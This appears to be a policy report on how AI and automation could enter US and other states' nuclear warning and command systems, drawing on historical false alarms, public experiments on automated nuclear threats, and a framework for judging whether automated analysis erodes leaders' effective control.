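The harm from an error depends on whether anyone can correct it in time. A mistaken forecast that a radar part will fail wastes a technician's afternoon. A false missile track is more serious, but an operator can drop it. If software discards the track of a real missile, the operator may never know there was a track to restore. Errors in the early stages seem minor if we assume that people at later stages will catch them, so a forecaster who rates their harm as moderate is also predicting that those people will keep checking.

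Political commitments to human control mostly cover the decision to use nuclear weapons. In a broader 2025 statement, which Mishra and Reiner quote, Strategic Command promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions. This still allows AI at every stage, provided a person remains involved.

The table applies the five tests to the four stages. The entries are judgements and describe the United States.

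| Test | Acquisition | Analysis | Selection | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of data | Very high | Very high | Low for the final choice, high for planning | Low for the order itself, higher for routing it |
| Existing automation | High | Medium to high | Low | High once a person starts it |
| Real examples | Many launches | Many single launches, no large attack | No presidential decision under missile attack | Many drills, no wartime missile launch |
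| Cost of an error | Moderate if people can check | Moderate if people can check, otherwise extreme | Extreme | Extreme and irreversible |
| Political commitment | Leaves room for AI | Leaves room for AI with a person involved | Reserves the choice for people | Requires a person in critical actions |

AI probably enters analysis first, because sensors already collect data automatically and too few people are available to interpret the data. Acquisition follows closely, and both stages rank well ahead of the other two. Implementation comes third, since machines already handle the messages and drills supply test cases. Selection comes last, but it is close enough to implementation that a small change in the weight of one test would reverse their order.

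The order of the stages also doesn't show the large differences within a stage. Within analysis, sorting missile tracks passes nearly every test, while judging whether a country has decided to start a war completely fails the test of examples. Similarly, choosing a radio link for sending an order is a much safer use of AI than concluding that an order has been given.

Some of the best candidates for early adoption fall outside the four stages. Software that predicts equipment failures can learn from years of maintenance records, its mistakes usually do little harm, and no pledge restricts it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists predictive maintenance and planning as areas where AI could help. AI will probably enter this kind of support work before it reaches the warning displays.

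### What the known programmes show

The clearest case of AI in use is Pathfinder, a NORAD system that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into a single picture. Previously the data stayed in separate systems. Mishra and Reiner write that operators now assess threats faster. But NORAD also watches for aircraft and cruise missiles, so its use of Pathfinder does not establish that machine learning helps warn of a ballistic missile attack.

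Software that sorts missile tracks is closer to decisions to use nuclear weapons. In January 2024 Defense News reported that Northrop Grumman, an American defence contractor, was developing a machine-learning program for the US Space Force to reduce false tracks. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, explains that the program uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi describes the benefits as conditional on the software succeeding, so it is safest to classify the program as research.

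The tests would pick out almost exactly this task. Examples are plentiful, the old software leaves operators with false tracks to clear, and the program provides an assessment of one object without having to interpret a war. The main danger is that a program that removes more false tracks will, all else being equal, also remove more real ones.

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, has a more ambitious project at an earlier stage. *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* is a request for proposals due by 24 September 2026, so the project has not yet reached a prototype. DIU wants software that combines radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports into a continuously updated account of space and missile threats. Results should appear within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. Normal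 traffic would be 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of about 5 gigabytes a minute, roughly 170 to 250 times as much. No staff could read that much data as it arrived, so this is a clear example of the data-volume test.

DIU also asks that alerts carry confidence scores and work with an analyst in the loop, with a person supervising, or automatically. On the ten-level scale, one product could therefore operate at level 5, level 6 or well above. The people who install it would choose the level, and later commanders might be able to raise it without buying anything new. Vendors must document their training and test data. The ability to generate or use synthetic data would count in a vendor's favour, presumably because real examples are limited.

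Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, treats this programme as missile defence, where operators must decide quickly how to use a small stock of expensive interceptors, and DIU doesn't present it as nuclear. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior officers see a key role for AI in command and control for Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. Automating the later stages is easier to defend there, because a mistaken shot usually wastes an interceptor, whereas a mistaken nuclear launch kills people on a vast scale. But missile defence and nuclear warning both deal with the same incoming missiles. If they come to share threat information, software that officials approved for aiming interceptors could end up informing a president's decision on nuclear use, without anyone having tested it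 for that purpose.

According to *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026), the use of AI for NC3 cybersecurity is already under way. The extent of its daily use is not public. It belongs to none of the four stages because it protects the network that serves them all. It does well on the tests, since ordinary networks provide a steady supply of real intrusions to learn from and a false alarm usually wastes only an analyst's time. A defensive tool that could cut connections by itself would be an exception, because a mistake could block a warning or an order. The harm would then depend on whether another link was working.

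American commanders have asked for more than these programmes would deliver. Cotton said in October 2024 that Strategic Command was developing AI-enabled decision support tools with humans in the lead. A month later, Trevithick reports, he said that if the president asked for something, he would rather come back with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. He also wanted to process intelligence faster and to know the state of his own forces. Those two tasks belong to the analysis stage, but preparing options is part of selection.

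Major General Ty Neuman proposed a use for AI in the implementation stage at a conference in March 2025. Neuman directs planning at Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates the land-based missiles and bombers. He wanted AI to find the fastest and most secure path for a message from the national leadership to the forces that would carry it out, because he thought a human operator couldn't pick the best path among so many signals, some of them compromised. He also insisted on a human in the loop to make sure the data were right. An operator could usefully check that the message had arrived unaltered, but approving a route that nobody can evaluate would add little.

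| Programme or proposal | Stage | Public status |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based launch detection | Acquisition and analysis | In use for decades |
| Pathfinder at NORAD | Analysis | In use |
| Northrop Grumman's track-sorting software | Analysis | Research, as of January 2024 |
| DIU's threat software | Analysis | Planned, as of September 2026 |
| AI for NC3 cybersecurity | Supports all four | Under way, extent not public |
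| Decision support at Strategic Command | Analysis and selection | Research, as of October 2024 |
| AI routing of launch messages | Implementation | Proposal, as of March 2025 |

These programmes support the forecast for the upstream stages but cast doubt on the order of implementation and selection. The tests put implementation slightly ahead, yet Strategic Command was already developing decision support when using AI to route messages was still only an officer's suggestion. One explanation is that the tests measure how easy and safe it is to introduce AI, but not how badly commanders want it. Time is shortest just before a presidential decision, so demand is strongest at selection, the stage least suited to AI. Cotton's remarks fit this explanation, but they also fit the possibility that "decision support" mostly means better intelligence summaries, which hardly count as selection.

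### How far integration has gone

Specialists' accounts of AI's current role in nuclear operations seem incompatible. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp said that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" among the Pentagon's uses of AI. Three months later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described integration as already under way.

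Most of this disagreement is about where NC3 ends. Shanahan starts from US doctrine, which separates the president's exercise of authority (nuclear command and control) from the means of carrying it out (NC3). The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems. Shanahan thinks it "all but certain" that AI will enter the many other networks and sensors that feed information into these systems but aren't classed as NC3. The Nuclear Threat Initiative includes intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting, decision support and even the wider information environment in NC3. Shanahan would place much of that outside NC3, but he worries about it for the same reasons.

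Other writers define the subject even more broadly. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) refers to the rapid integration of AI into "nuclear and nuclear-related weapon systems", which could include an aircraft or missile that carries conventional weapons most of the time. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (June 2026) includes software that predicts when an adversary is about to launch, so that the United States can disable the missile first. Such software has fewer relevant examples to learn from than launch-detection software does, because satellites detect many launches but few of them follow the preparations a country would make for a nuclear war.

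The word "AI" is similarly ambiguous. Mishra and Reiner include rule-based programs when they write that automation and AI have been integral to nuclear operations for decades. Their claim is compatible with Shanahan's if he is thinking of newer models. Scharre and Depp are comparing priorities. They use the example of cybersecurity to point out that a project can have a low priority in a department as large as the Pentagon and still make progress.

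Shanahan's statement about intentions is hard to reconcile with what officers had already said in public. Neuman had said six months earlier that AI had to be part of the next generation of NC3. In its 2025 statement to Congress, Strategic Command described bridging the gap towards adopting AI in the "nuclear systems architecture". Shanahan may have been looking for evidence of an approved programme rather than ambitions, or he may have had in mind only systems that shape the launch decision. The department's move to use AI in cybersecurity is also hard to reconcile with his statement, since software that defends NC3 networks is part of NC3 on any ordinary reading. Either the department made that move after he wrote or he did not regard it as direct integration.

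The public evidence supports Shanahan on the narrowest definition of integration, because no state is known to have put machine learning into the formal procedure by which its leader orders a nuclear strike. Integration has begun if the definition includes support for NC3 and the systems that feed it. This wider definition is better for studying influence on a president, who cannot tell which side of an administrative boundary information came from, but almost any military use of AI can qualify, including uses that would never affect a nuclear decision. A forecaster would do best to name a particular program and ask whose judgement its output informs.

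### When fear reverses the order

The five tests favour the upstream stages partly because they treat a mistaken launch as the worst outcome. But a government may be more afraid of failing to launch. If its leaders could die in the first minutes of a war, an enemy might hope to escape retaliation by killing them, which strategists call decapitation. Automating selection or implementation would remove that hope, because the government could still retaliate after its leaders were killed.

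Let *d* be the amount by which leaders expect guaranteed retaliation to reduce the chance of an enemy first strike, and let *f* be the added chance that an automatic system launches by mistake over the same period. If leaders regard the two outcomes as about equally disastrous, automation will look worthwhile to them when

$$d > f$$

For a state with submarines that can survive an attack and officers who can still order retaliation, *d* is close to zero and the ordinary tests apply. It is much larger for a state with vulnerable forces and a single leader. Neither *d* nor *f* can be measured. Frightened leaders are likely to overestimate *d*, and their engineers may be reluctant to tell them how little anyone knows about *f*.

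Perimeter is the obvious precedent, and the argument has had American supporters too. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a 2019 article by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who thought the United States might need an automated response system based on AI because new weapons left so little time to react.

A government can prepare for decapitation by authorizing other people to act, as well as by automation. US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority to commanders in various circumstances. India's cabinet security committee approves alternative chains of command for retaliation, according to a 2003 official statement cited in Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026). An officer with delegated authority might launch without good cause, but can also recognize a situation that the planners never imagined.

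AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* goes further and argues that no government is likely to hand the launch decision to a machine, now or in the future. This is a reasonable forecast for most states, but it is too strong as a universal claim because Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* calls using AI for automated retaliation highly risky and advises against it, which would be unnecessary if no government would ever consider it.

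Even the Soviet case does not completely reverse the order, because the Soviet Union automated part of its analysis of American intentions before it automated retaliation. VRYAN was already influencing Soviet assessments in 1983, two years before Perimeter entered service. Fear of a first strike drove both projects, so a forecaster who sees a state growing more afraid should watch for automation in both analysis and retaliation.

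### Threats backed by a machine

A government might also automate a launch to make its threats more believable. Carrying out a nuclear threat against another nuclear power would probably be suicidal, so the target may suspect a bluff. An automatic launch system removes a leader's chance to back down. The economist Thomas Schelling compared this kind of commitment to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken.

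Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea on the people it is supposed to frighten, in three preregistered experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first version, President Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. Participants then read a second version, in which he explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one form of the threat Putin kept control of the decision, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically as soon as Russia's early-warning systems detected the missiles or aircraft.

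The researchers measured the credibility of the threat by asking how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. They measured its effectiveness by asking whether Britain should cross the line anyway.

The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public, about half of whom read each form of the explicit threat. Making the threat explicit raised the share who thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line from 35% after the vague warning to 56%, and reduced support for crossing the line from 54% to 45%. Automation added to the effect. Participants who read about the machine put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher, and the chance of an accidental launch about 13 points higher, than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing the line (20% compared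 with 11%).

That experiment made the contrast as stark as possible by telling one group that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. In February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people but left out that statement. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its extra effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

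In the third experiment, in October 2024, 117 members of the British Parliament each read both forms of the explicit threat in random order. Their results were nearly the opposite of the public's.

| Average answer from members of Parliament | Vague warning | Explicit, Putin decides | Explicit, machine launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
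| Effectiveness of the threat, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of an accidental launch | Not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation made no significant difference to how likely the members thought nuclear use was or how much they feared an accident. It did make them a little more willing to back down. The effect was 0.18 points on the seven-point scale, or a drop of about 9 percentage points in the share who would support crossing the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that members may have felt less sure of their estimates when they could not reason with the other side, or may have thought a machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters. Both explanations are plausible, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

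These results are weak evidence that a government would gain much by automating. The effect on politicians, who matter most, was small and appeared in one of the two measures of a successful threat. The scenario also favoured automation, because participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove that it had given up control and kept no hidden override. The experiments also tested coercion, so they do not show how a state would behave if it feared decapitation. A system built for threats works only if the other side knows about it and believes that it is running, but a state could keep a retaliatory system off, and even secret, until a crisis.

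### Other nuclear states

The upstream forecast is easiest to apply to China, because China is expanding its warning network now. Its November 2025 white paper lists strategic early warning, command and control, and rapid response among the capabilities it is developing. Saalman cites outside reports of new long-range radars and warning satellites, and finds signs in technical and industry sources that Chinese radars and early-warning aircraft use AI. China can design machine learning into new equipment, which is easier than adding it to machines from the 1980s. It has not disclosed which parts of its nuclear command, if any, use AI.

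Chinese specialists have also written about the fear that could reverse the order. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University, which Saalman summarizes, warned that American AI might learn to track mobile missile launchers and so threaten China's ability to retaliate. It suggested attacking and deceiving the enemy's sensors and strengthening missile silos. This is only one academic report, but it shows that analysts can take this fear seriously and still look first to concealment and protection.

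Conclusions about Russia warrant the least confidence. Russia inherited Perimeter, and it is missing from Schwartz and Horowitz's list of policy commitments on AI in nuclear command, which includes the other four states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers. These are reasons to watch the later stages more closely in Russia, but they are not evidence that it plans to use AI in them. Shanahan's finding that no state had shown an intention to put AI directly into NC3 also covered Russia.

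In 2022, Britain and France joined the United States in a paper promising human control over actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. The paper does not mention AI, as Shanahan points out. Neither Britain nor France has published much about its own programmes. Both keep nuclear missiles on submarines that are hard to find, so they should feel less pressure to automate retaliation than a state with exposed forces. Britain also hosts one of the American early-warning radars, so software the United States adds to its warning network might shape what British officials see before Britain adopts any of its own.

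Differences in secrecy distort all these comparisons. Saalman found that the United States publishes by far the most official material on AI and nuclear weapons, with China a distant second. This is why most known programmes are American, and the list would look much the same if China had moved faster and published less.

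## How automated attack characterization frames a threat assessment conference

If nuclear warning systems use AI mainly for analysis, decision-makers will usually receive its output on a conference call, as part of the attack characterization. That description shapes the discussion before anyone speaks. Much of the public evidence on how it does so dates from 1978 to 1980, when a series of false alarms led to a Senate investigation. The government has also declassified White House staff notes on individual calls.

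### Three kinds of call

In 1980 four command posts judged warnings together: NORAD in Colorado, Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and its alternate in Maryland. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), written by two US senators for the Senate Armed Services Committee, describes three kinds of conference that these posts could hold.

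A missile display conference linked the duty officers at the command posts. According to Marsh's Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985), any of these officers could call one when the warning system indicated a possible threat. NORAD's operators checked the report with the sensor site while colleagues looked for solar activity and known satellites. The conference ended when NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat to North America.

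If the commander thought there might be a threat, the next step was a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They had to work out the nature of the threat and order the first steps to protect US forces, such as preparing bombers for take-off. If the threat persisted, a missile attack conference would bring in all the senior officials, including the president. Nobody had convened a missile attack conference when Marsh wrote.

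Under White House rules from February 1977, the Pentagon put the duty officer of the White House Communications Agency on the line for a threat assessment conference, and the president did not take part. A NORAD assessment of medium or high was enough to turn the call into a missile attack conference immediately. The national security adviser or a deputy then joined, and the senior person on the line could ask for the president without getting clearance.

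Marsh gives a slightly different test, in which NORAD's commander reported either low or high confidence, and "high" meant that two types of sensors had confirmed the threat. Marsh wrote eight years after the White House rules, and the procedures had changed by then, so both accounts may be right.

Convening a threat assessment conference also triggered other actions. In June 1980, during the false alarm from the faulty chip, the Pentagon's duty officer called one to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. All the command posts already believed the data were false. But an airborne command post in the Pacific prepared for take-off because the conference required it, and it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

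After the false alarms of 3 and 6 June 1980, the military tightened its rules and changed the Joint Chiefs' procedures for emergency conferences (Budura, 1980, *3/6 June False Indications*). Strategic Air Command would no longer raise its readiness until NORAD reported medium or high confidence, or until data arrived directly from the sensors. This protected the bomber crews from a fault in NORAD's outgoing messages, but it also made Strategic Air Command's response depend more on the confidence rating.

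The names of the calls have changed too. Strategic Command's 2011 instruction, which Hayes quotes, refers to National Event and National Threat conferences. The new names suggest a similar progression, from finding out what happened to judging whether it threatens the country.

### How few events reached senior people

Marsh obtained yearly counts of the conferences from NORAD. The routine ones dealt with sensor changes and with launches or other detections that posed no threat.

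| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Missile display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Over these seven years, duty officers held nearly 18,000 routine conferences and 999 conferences on possible threats. Only six events went on to a threat assessment conference, or about one for every 167 conferences on possible threats. Senior officials therefore heard only about the events that duty officers found hardest to dismiss, and had good reason to take such a call seriously, although none of the six events was an attack.

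The counts are inexact. A White House memorandum from 21 June 1978 described that day's threat assessment call as the third of the year, but NORAD's figures show only two for all of 1978. Either NORAD missed a call or the two offices counted differently.

The absence of threat assessment conferences after 1980 is also weaker evidence of better equipment than it seems. Marsh explains that under the newer practice, NORAD's commander would probably stop the process if the sensor site did not confirm the report, so some alarms that once led to such a conference no longer would. Conferences on possible threats rose almost sixfold over the same period, which Marsh attributes to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference.

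### Three calls

The call of 21 June 1978 began at 4:42 p.m. and ended at 4:49, when NORAD found a computer error in PARCS, a radar in North Dakota. William Odom, the military assistant to National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, wrote a short note about it the same day, *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978). He thought an attack had been very unlikely from the beginning because PARCS was one of the last sensors in the warning sequence. It picks up intercontinental missiles near the end of their flight, so satellites and the radars further north should have detected a real attack first.

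In this case a computer raised the alarm, and people knew which detections should have come before it. Discovering the computer's mistake settled the matter. The call still lasted seven minutes, which suggests that nobody wanted to end it just because those earlier detections were missing.

The alarm of 9 November 1979 was far more convincing. According to the National Security Archive, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet ballistic missiles approaching North America. They were displaying the test program, a simulation of a Soviet attack that had reached NORAD's live system. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) reports that NORAD's commander was later unsure whether a person, the computer or both had caused the error. According to Wright's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015),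 operators saw what looked like an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The same information appeared at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, so it did not look like a local fault.

Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a report that accompanies Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*. Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly, without going through NORAD's computers. Within a minute, officers there had noticed anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars and satellites were working and had detected no missiles or launches. People compared the complete attack supplied by the computer with the live sensor data, and concluded that it was false because the sensors had detected none of it.

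Estimates of how long this took range from three to eight minutes, probably because they measure different things. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives three minutes for the transmission of the test data and eight for NORAD to conclude with confidence that no strategic attack was under way. Brown wrote that the conference had judged the threat spurious less than six minutes after the first alarm. By the end of the episode, ten fighters and the president's command aircraft for nuclear war had taken off, the latter without the president on board.

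The National Security Archive quotes an account of the alarm by Robert Gates, who had served on the National Security Council staff and later became defence secretary. In his account, Odom woke Brzezinski to report about 250 missiles, then rang back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president, Odom rang again to say that other warning systems had not detected any launches. The story is second-hand, and its numbers match neither the Archive's figure nor Brown's, so it may combine more than one alarm. It suggests how quickly a larger number could change the way an official understood an event when he had only the reported numbers and no screen to examine.

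The call of March 1980 concerned real missiles, which Soviet forces launched from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. The warning computers used each missile's track so far to calculate a "fan", the area where it might land. One fan took in Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reports that the Pentagon convened a conference at 9:32 p.m. and ended it five minutes later, once it was clear that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Odom mentions two missiles, but Hart and Goldwater count four.

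The people on the call knew that launches from the Kurils were not unusual, which made an attack less likely but did not rule one out. The impact point settled the question. Odom thought that the duty officers might have avoided the conference but that convening it was prudent. The prediction was an early estimate rather than a malfunction in the ordinary sense, and part of its wide margin of error covered North America.

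### What the description settles before anyone speaks

By the time people join a call, the characterization has largely fixed five things:

- The question they discuss. A screen full of missile tracks leads people to ask whether the attack is real. If the screen reported a disagreement between computers, they would probably ask which computer was wrong.
- The default answer. An attack stays on the screen until someone shows that it is false, so the doubters have to do the work. In March 1980, Strategic Air Command changed its readiness two minutes before the conference began. Procedures can strengthen the default. For regional missiles, the 2011 instruction that Hayes quotes tells the warning centre to give a "worst case" scenario, along with any information it knows to be false. The script for the first voice report covers the number of launches, the country they came from and the areas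 at risk, but it has no line for the chance that the report is wrong.
- The number of missiles and their targets. Marsh warns that four or five missiles can look like 30, especially when there is debris, and that a satellite and a radar can place one launch in two locations, so that it appears as two.
- The people who join. In 1977 an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained launch called for a separate conference, known as NUCFLASH, which also brought in the secretary of state once the president was connected. Whether a diplomat was on the line could therefore depend on the label.
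- The time left. In Marsh's model, an intercontinental missile leaves the president between 13.5 and 20.5 minutes to decide, depending on how soon radar confirms the launch and how long it takes to carry out an order. For a missile from a nearby submarine, the president has 2.5 minutes at best, and none at all if confirmation is slow.

If software mistakes an intercontinental missile for a submarine-launched one, the president appears to have much less time to decide, and the officers on the call have a reason to stop checking the warning and start discussing a response.

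The apparent scale of an attack is particularly difficult to interpret. Marsh writes that a large launch generally makes the decision easier because it strongly indicates a real attack. This is sensible if errors tend to produce one or two stray tracks, but it fails for simulated data, because engineers design test attacks to look real. On 9 November, the scale of the supposed attack helped make it convincing.

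People on the call can resist the framing set by the automated characterization. In all three calls, they rejected the idea of an attack within eight minutes of starting, and Brown concluded that human judgement could override computer mistakes. They also have some freedom to disregard the procedures. In October 1979, a West Coast radar indicated with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile towards Oregon. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) notes that the duty officer should technically have started a NUCFLASH call, which would have brought in Brown and Brzezinski. The officers considered starting one but decided not to.

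This record is reassuring about alarms in peacetime, when officers expect a warning to be false, but it is much weaker evidence about a crisis. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same false alerts could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. Officers might then have been more nervous, and the live sensors might have shown real launches that seemed to support the false alerts. Even in peacetime the alarm could be frightening. Odom told Brzezinski that the October call had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

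### What a learned model would add

The computers of 1980 mostly reported physical estimates, such as the number of missiles and their impact points. Officers could check an impact point against data from another radar or wait for the track to develop. A machine-learning model could also supply a missile type, a likely intent, a probability of attack or a written summary. Each of these would also frame the officers' discussion, and would be harder to check during the call.

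Using a model to identify missile type is the smallest change, because sensors already compare what they detect with known missiles. But a learned classifier usually returns the closest match from a fixed list, even for an object unlike anything in its training data, unless its designers include an "unknown" option. The 2011 instruction treats mistyping a regional missile as a reporting error because the type "prompts certain actions at the operational and strategic levels". A wrong type from a model could prompt the same actions, and officers might find it harder to see why the model produced it.

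Judging intent is a much bigger step, because no satellite can detect whether a launch is an exercise, an accident or the start of a war. A model would have to infer this from evidence such as troop movements, intercepted messages and past behaviour. In March 1980 the officers on the call could treat the Soviet habit of launching from the Kurils as one consideration among several. If software had already labelled the launch "probable attack" or "routine exercise", they would have begun with an answer to the question they were supposed to discuss. A "routine exercise" label would have been dangerous if it was wrong.

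A probability seems more modest, because it admits uncertainty. Its meaning depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the sensors detected anything. Let *A* stand for an attack and *E* for the sensor evidence. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(\text{not } A \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid \text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)}$$

Suppose the evidence is 1,000 times as likely if there is an attack as if there is not. If the chance of an attack beforehand was 1 in 100,000, the evidence raises it to about 1%. In a grave crisis, when the chance beforehand might be 1 in 100, the same evidence raises it to about 91%. A model trained on simulated cases, half of which were attacks, would estimate the probability at about 99.9% if its developers never corrected for the share of attacks in the training data.

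The differences between these figures come entirely from the starting assumption, which is a political judgement about the state of the world. A commander who rates confidence as low, medium or high makes that judgement too, but colleagues can ask the commander about it on the call. With a model, they would need to know what its developers had assumed and whether anyone had updated it that week.

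Someone would also have to decide which probabilities count as medium. Under the 1977 rule, that decision would have determined when the national security adviser joined the call. If the cut-off were 30%, a rise in the model's output from 29% to 31% would turn a threat assessment conference into a missile attack conference, although the evidence had hardly changed.

A written summary can alter the framing without containing any false statement. Two accurate summaries of the March 1980 launch might have read as follows:

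- "Soviet missile in flight. Possible impact area includes Alaska, Canada and Oregon."
- "Soviet launches from a site in regular use. Impact area still very uncertain."

The first version encourages discussion of how to protect US forces, and the second encourages people to wait for more data. Human briefers also have to choose between such versions, but a listener can interrupt them to ask what they left out. A model might answer that question too, but with another summary that the listener would have little time to check.

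Summaries can also remove signs that something is wrong. In June 1980, officers recognized the false data partly because the reported number of missiles kept changing with no logical pattern and command posts had different numbers. Hart and Goldwater list both among the reasons people gave for dismissing the attack. A model that reconciled the conflicting numbers into a single summary would have hidden both signs.

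People already do some of this reconciling. The 2011 instruction mentions "walkers", who Hayes thinks are probably officers who move between consoles. He thinks they look for anomalies and connect information that separate computers and specialists would miss, and he sees their work as a forerunner of AI support. Software could do this work faster, but a walker who finds that two screens conflict can tell the commander, whereas a model built to produce a single account may resolve the conflict without reporting it.

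### Why it might still help

The best argument for learned models is that they could dismiss false tracks before those tracks frame a discussion. In 1983 duty officers held nearly ten missile display conferences a day. Software that resolved more of the ordinary cases would leave people more time for the strange ones. Older software sometimes sorted tracks badly. Odom (1979), in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, doubted that a falling space object had caused the October 1979 alarm, partly because the software was supposed to tell such objects from missiles. A year later, Hart and Goldwater attributed the alarm to a rocket body close to falling out of orbit. If they were right, the software had failed to make that distinction.

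A model could also express uncertainty better than a word or a fan does. A fan only outlines an area on a map, so a small chance of an impact in Oregon looks the same as a large one. With enough recorded launches, a model could shade the area by probability and update the shading every few seconds. Its developers could check these probabilities, because about 2% of the missiles given a 2% chance of landing outside the usual test area should do so. Nobody can check a commander's use of "medium" this way unless the commander first says what percentage it means.

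This would have helped more in some of the three calls than in others. In June 1978, software could have immediately flagged that satellites and northern radars should already have detected the attack. An ordinary rule could have made this comparison without machine learning.

In November 1979, a model's usefulness would have depended on its data source. A model that read only NORAD's processed display would have described the simulated attack. One connected directly to the satellites and radars could have flagged within seconds that their data conflicted with the display. Officers noticed the conflict in about a minute, so the model would have saved little time there, but it might have shortened the several minutes they then needed to be sure. It is hard to say whether that would have kept the fighters and the president's command aircraft on the ground.

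March 1980 seems to be the most favourable case for automated characterization, because Soviet launches from the area were common enough to provide examples. A model trained on them would probably have predicted an impact in Kamchatka sooner, and the conference might never have taken place. But the correct prediction would have depended partly on the assumption that this launch would end like the earlier ones, and an enemy disguising an attack as an exercise would try to exploit that assumption. The safer design would base the predicted impact on the missile's measured path and report the site's history separately, so that people on the call could decide how much weight to give it.

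Software could also list the sensors that should have detected the attack by now but have not, and show when the next one should detect it. This would make the missing evidence part of the discussion from the start, without requiring the software to judge intent. It would help most with intercontinental missiles, because there is usually time to wait for a radar to confirm the attack. If a submarine launched missiles from close to the coast, the next detection might come after the president's time to decide had run out.

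## Judging whether automated analysis shifts control

Officials often answer worries about AI in nuclear command by naming the person who decides. Air Force Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, whom Trevithick quotes, promised that "there will always be a human making the decision" to use a nuclear weapon, and that this human will be the president. He was describing formal authority, the legal or procedural right to make a decision. It is harder to establish whether the president also has effective control. Effective control is how much the outcome would have changed if the person with formal authority had judged differently, based on information that person could test.

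In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin imagines software that takes in satellite and radar data, works through every later step without a human, and then gives the national leader a high-confidence recommendation. The leader is free to refuse it. Lin writes that this technically keeps a human in the loop but is "hardly reassuring", because the leader has only the information the software supplied.

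### A test for effective control

An analyst can look for such cases by treating the outcome as a function of two things, the leader's judgement *J* and the machine's analysis *M*:

$$\text{outcome} = f(J, M)$$

Judgement here means the aims and standards a leader brings to the decision, such as how much proof of an attack to demand and how many deaths to accept. The analyst first changes the analysis while holding the judgement fixed, and sees whether the outcome changes. The analyst then repeats the test, holding the analysis fixed and replacing the leader with one who judges differently.

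Suppose Leader A will launch if the chance of a real attack is at least 90%, and Leader B will never launch before a warhead has landed.

| | Analysis gives a 1% chance of attack | Analysis gives a 95% chance of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Leader A | Waits | Launches |
| Leader B | Waits | Waits |

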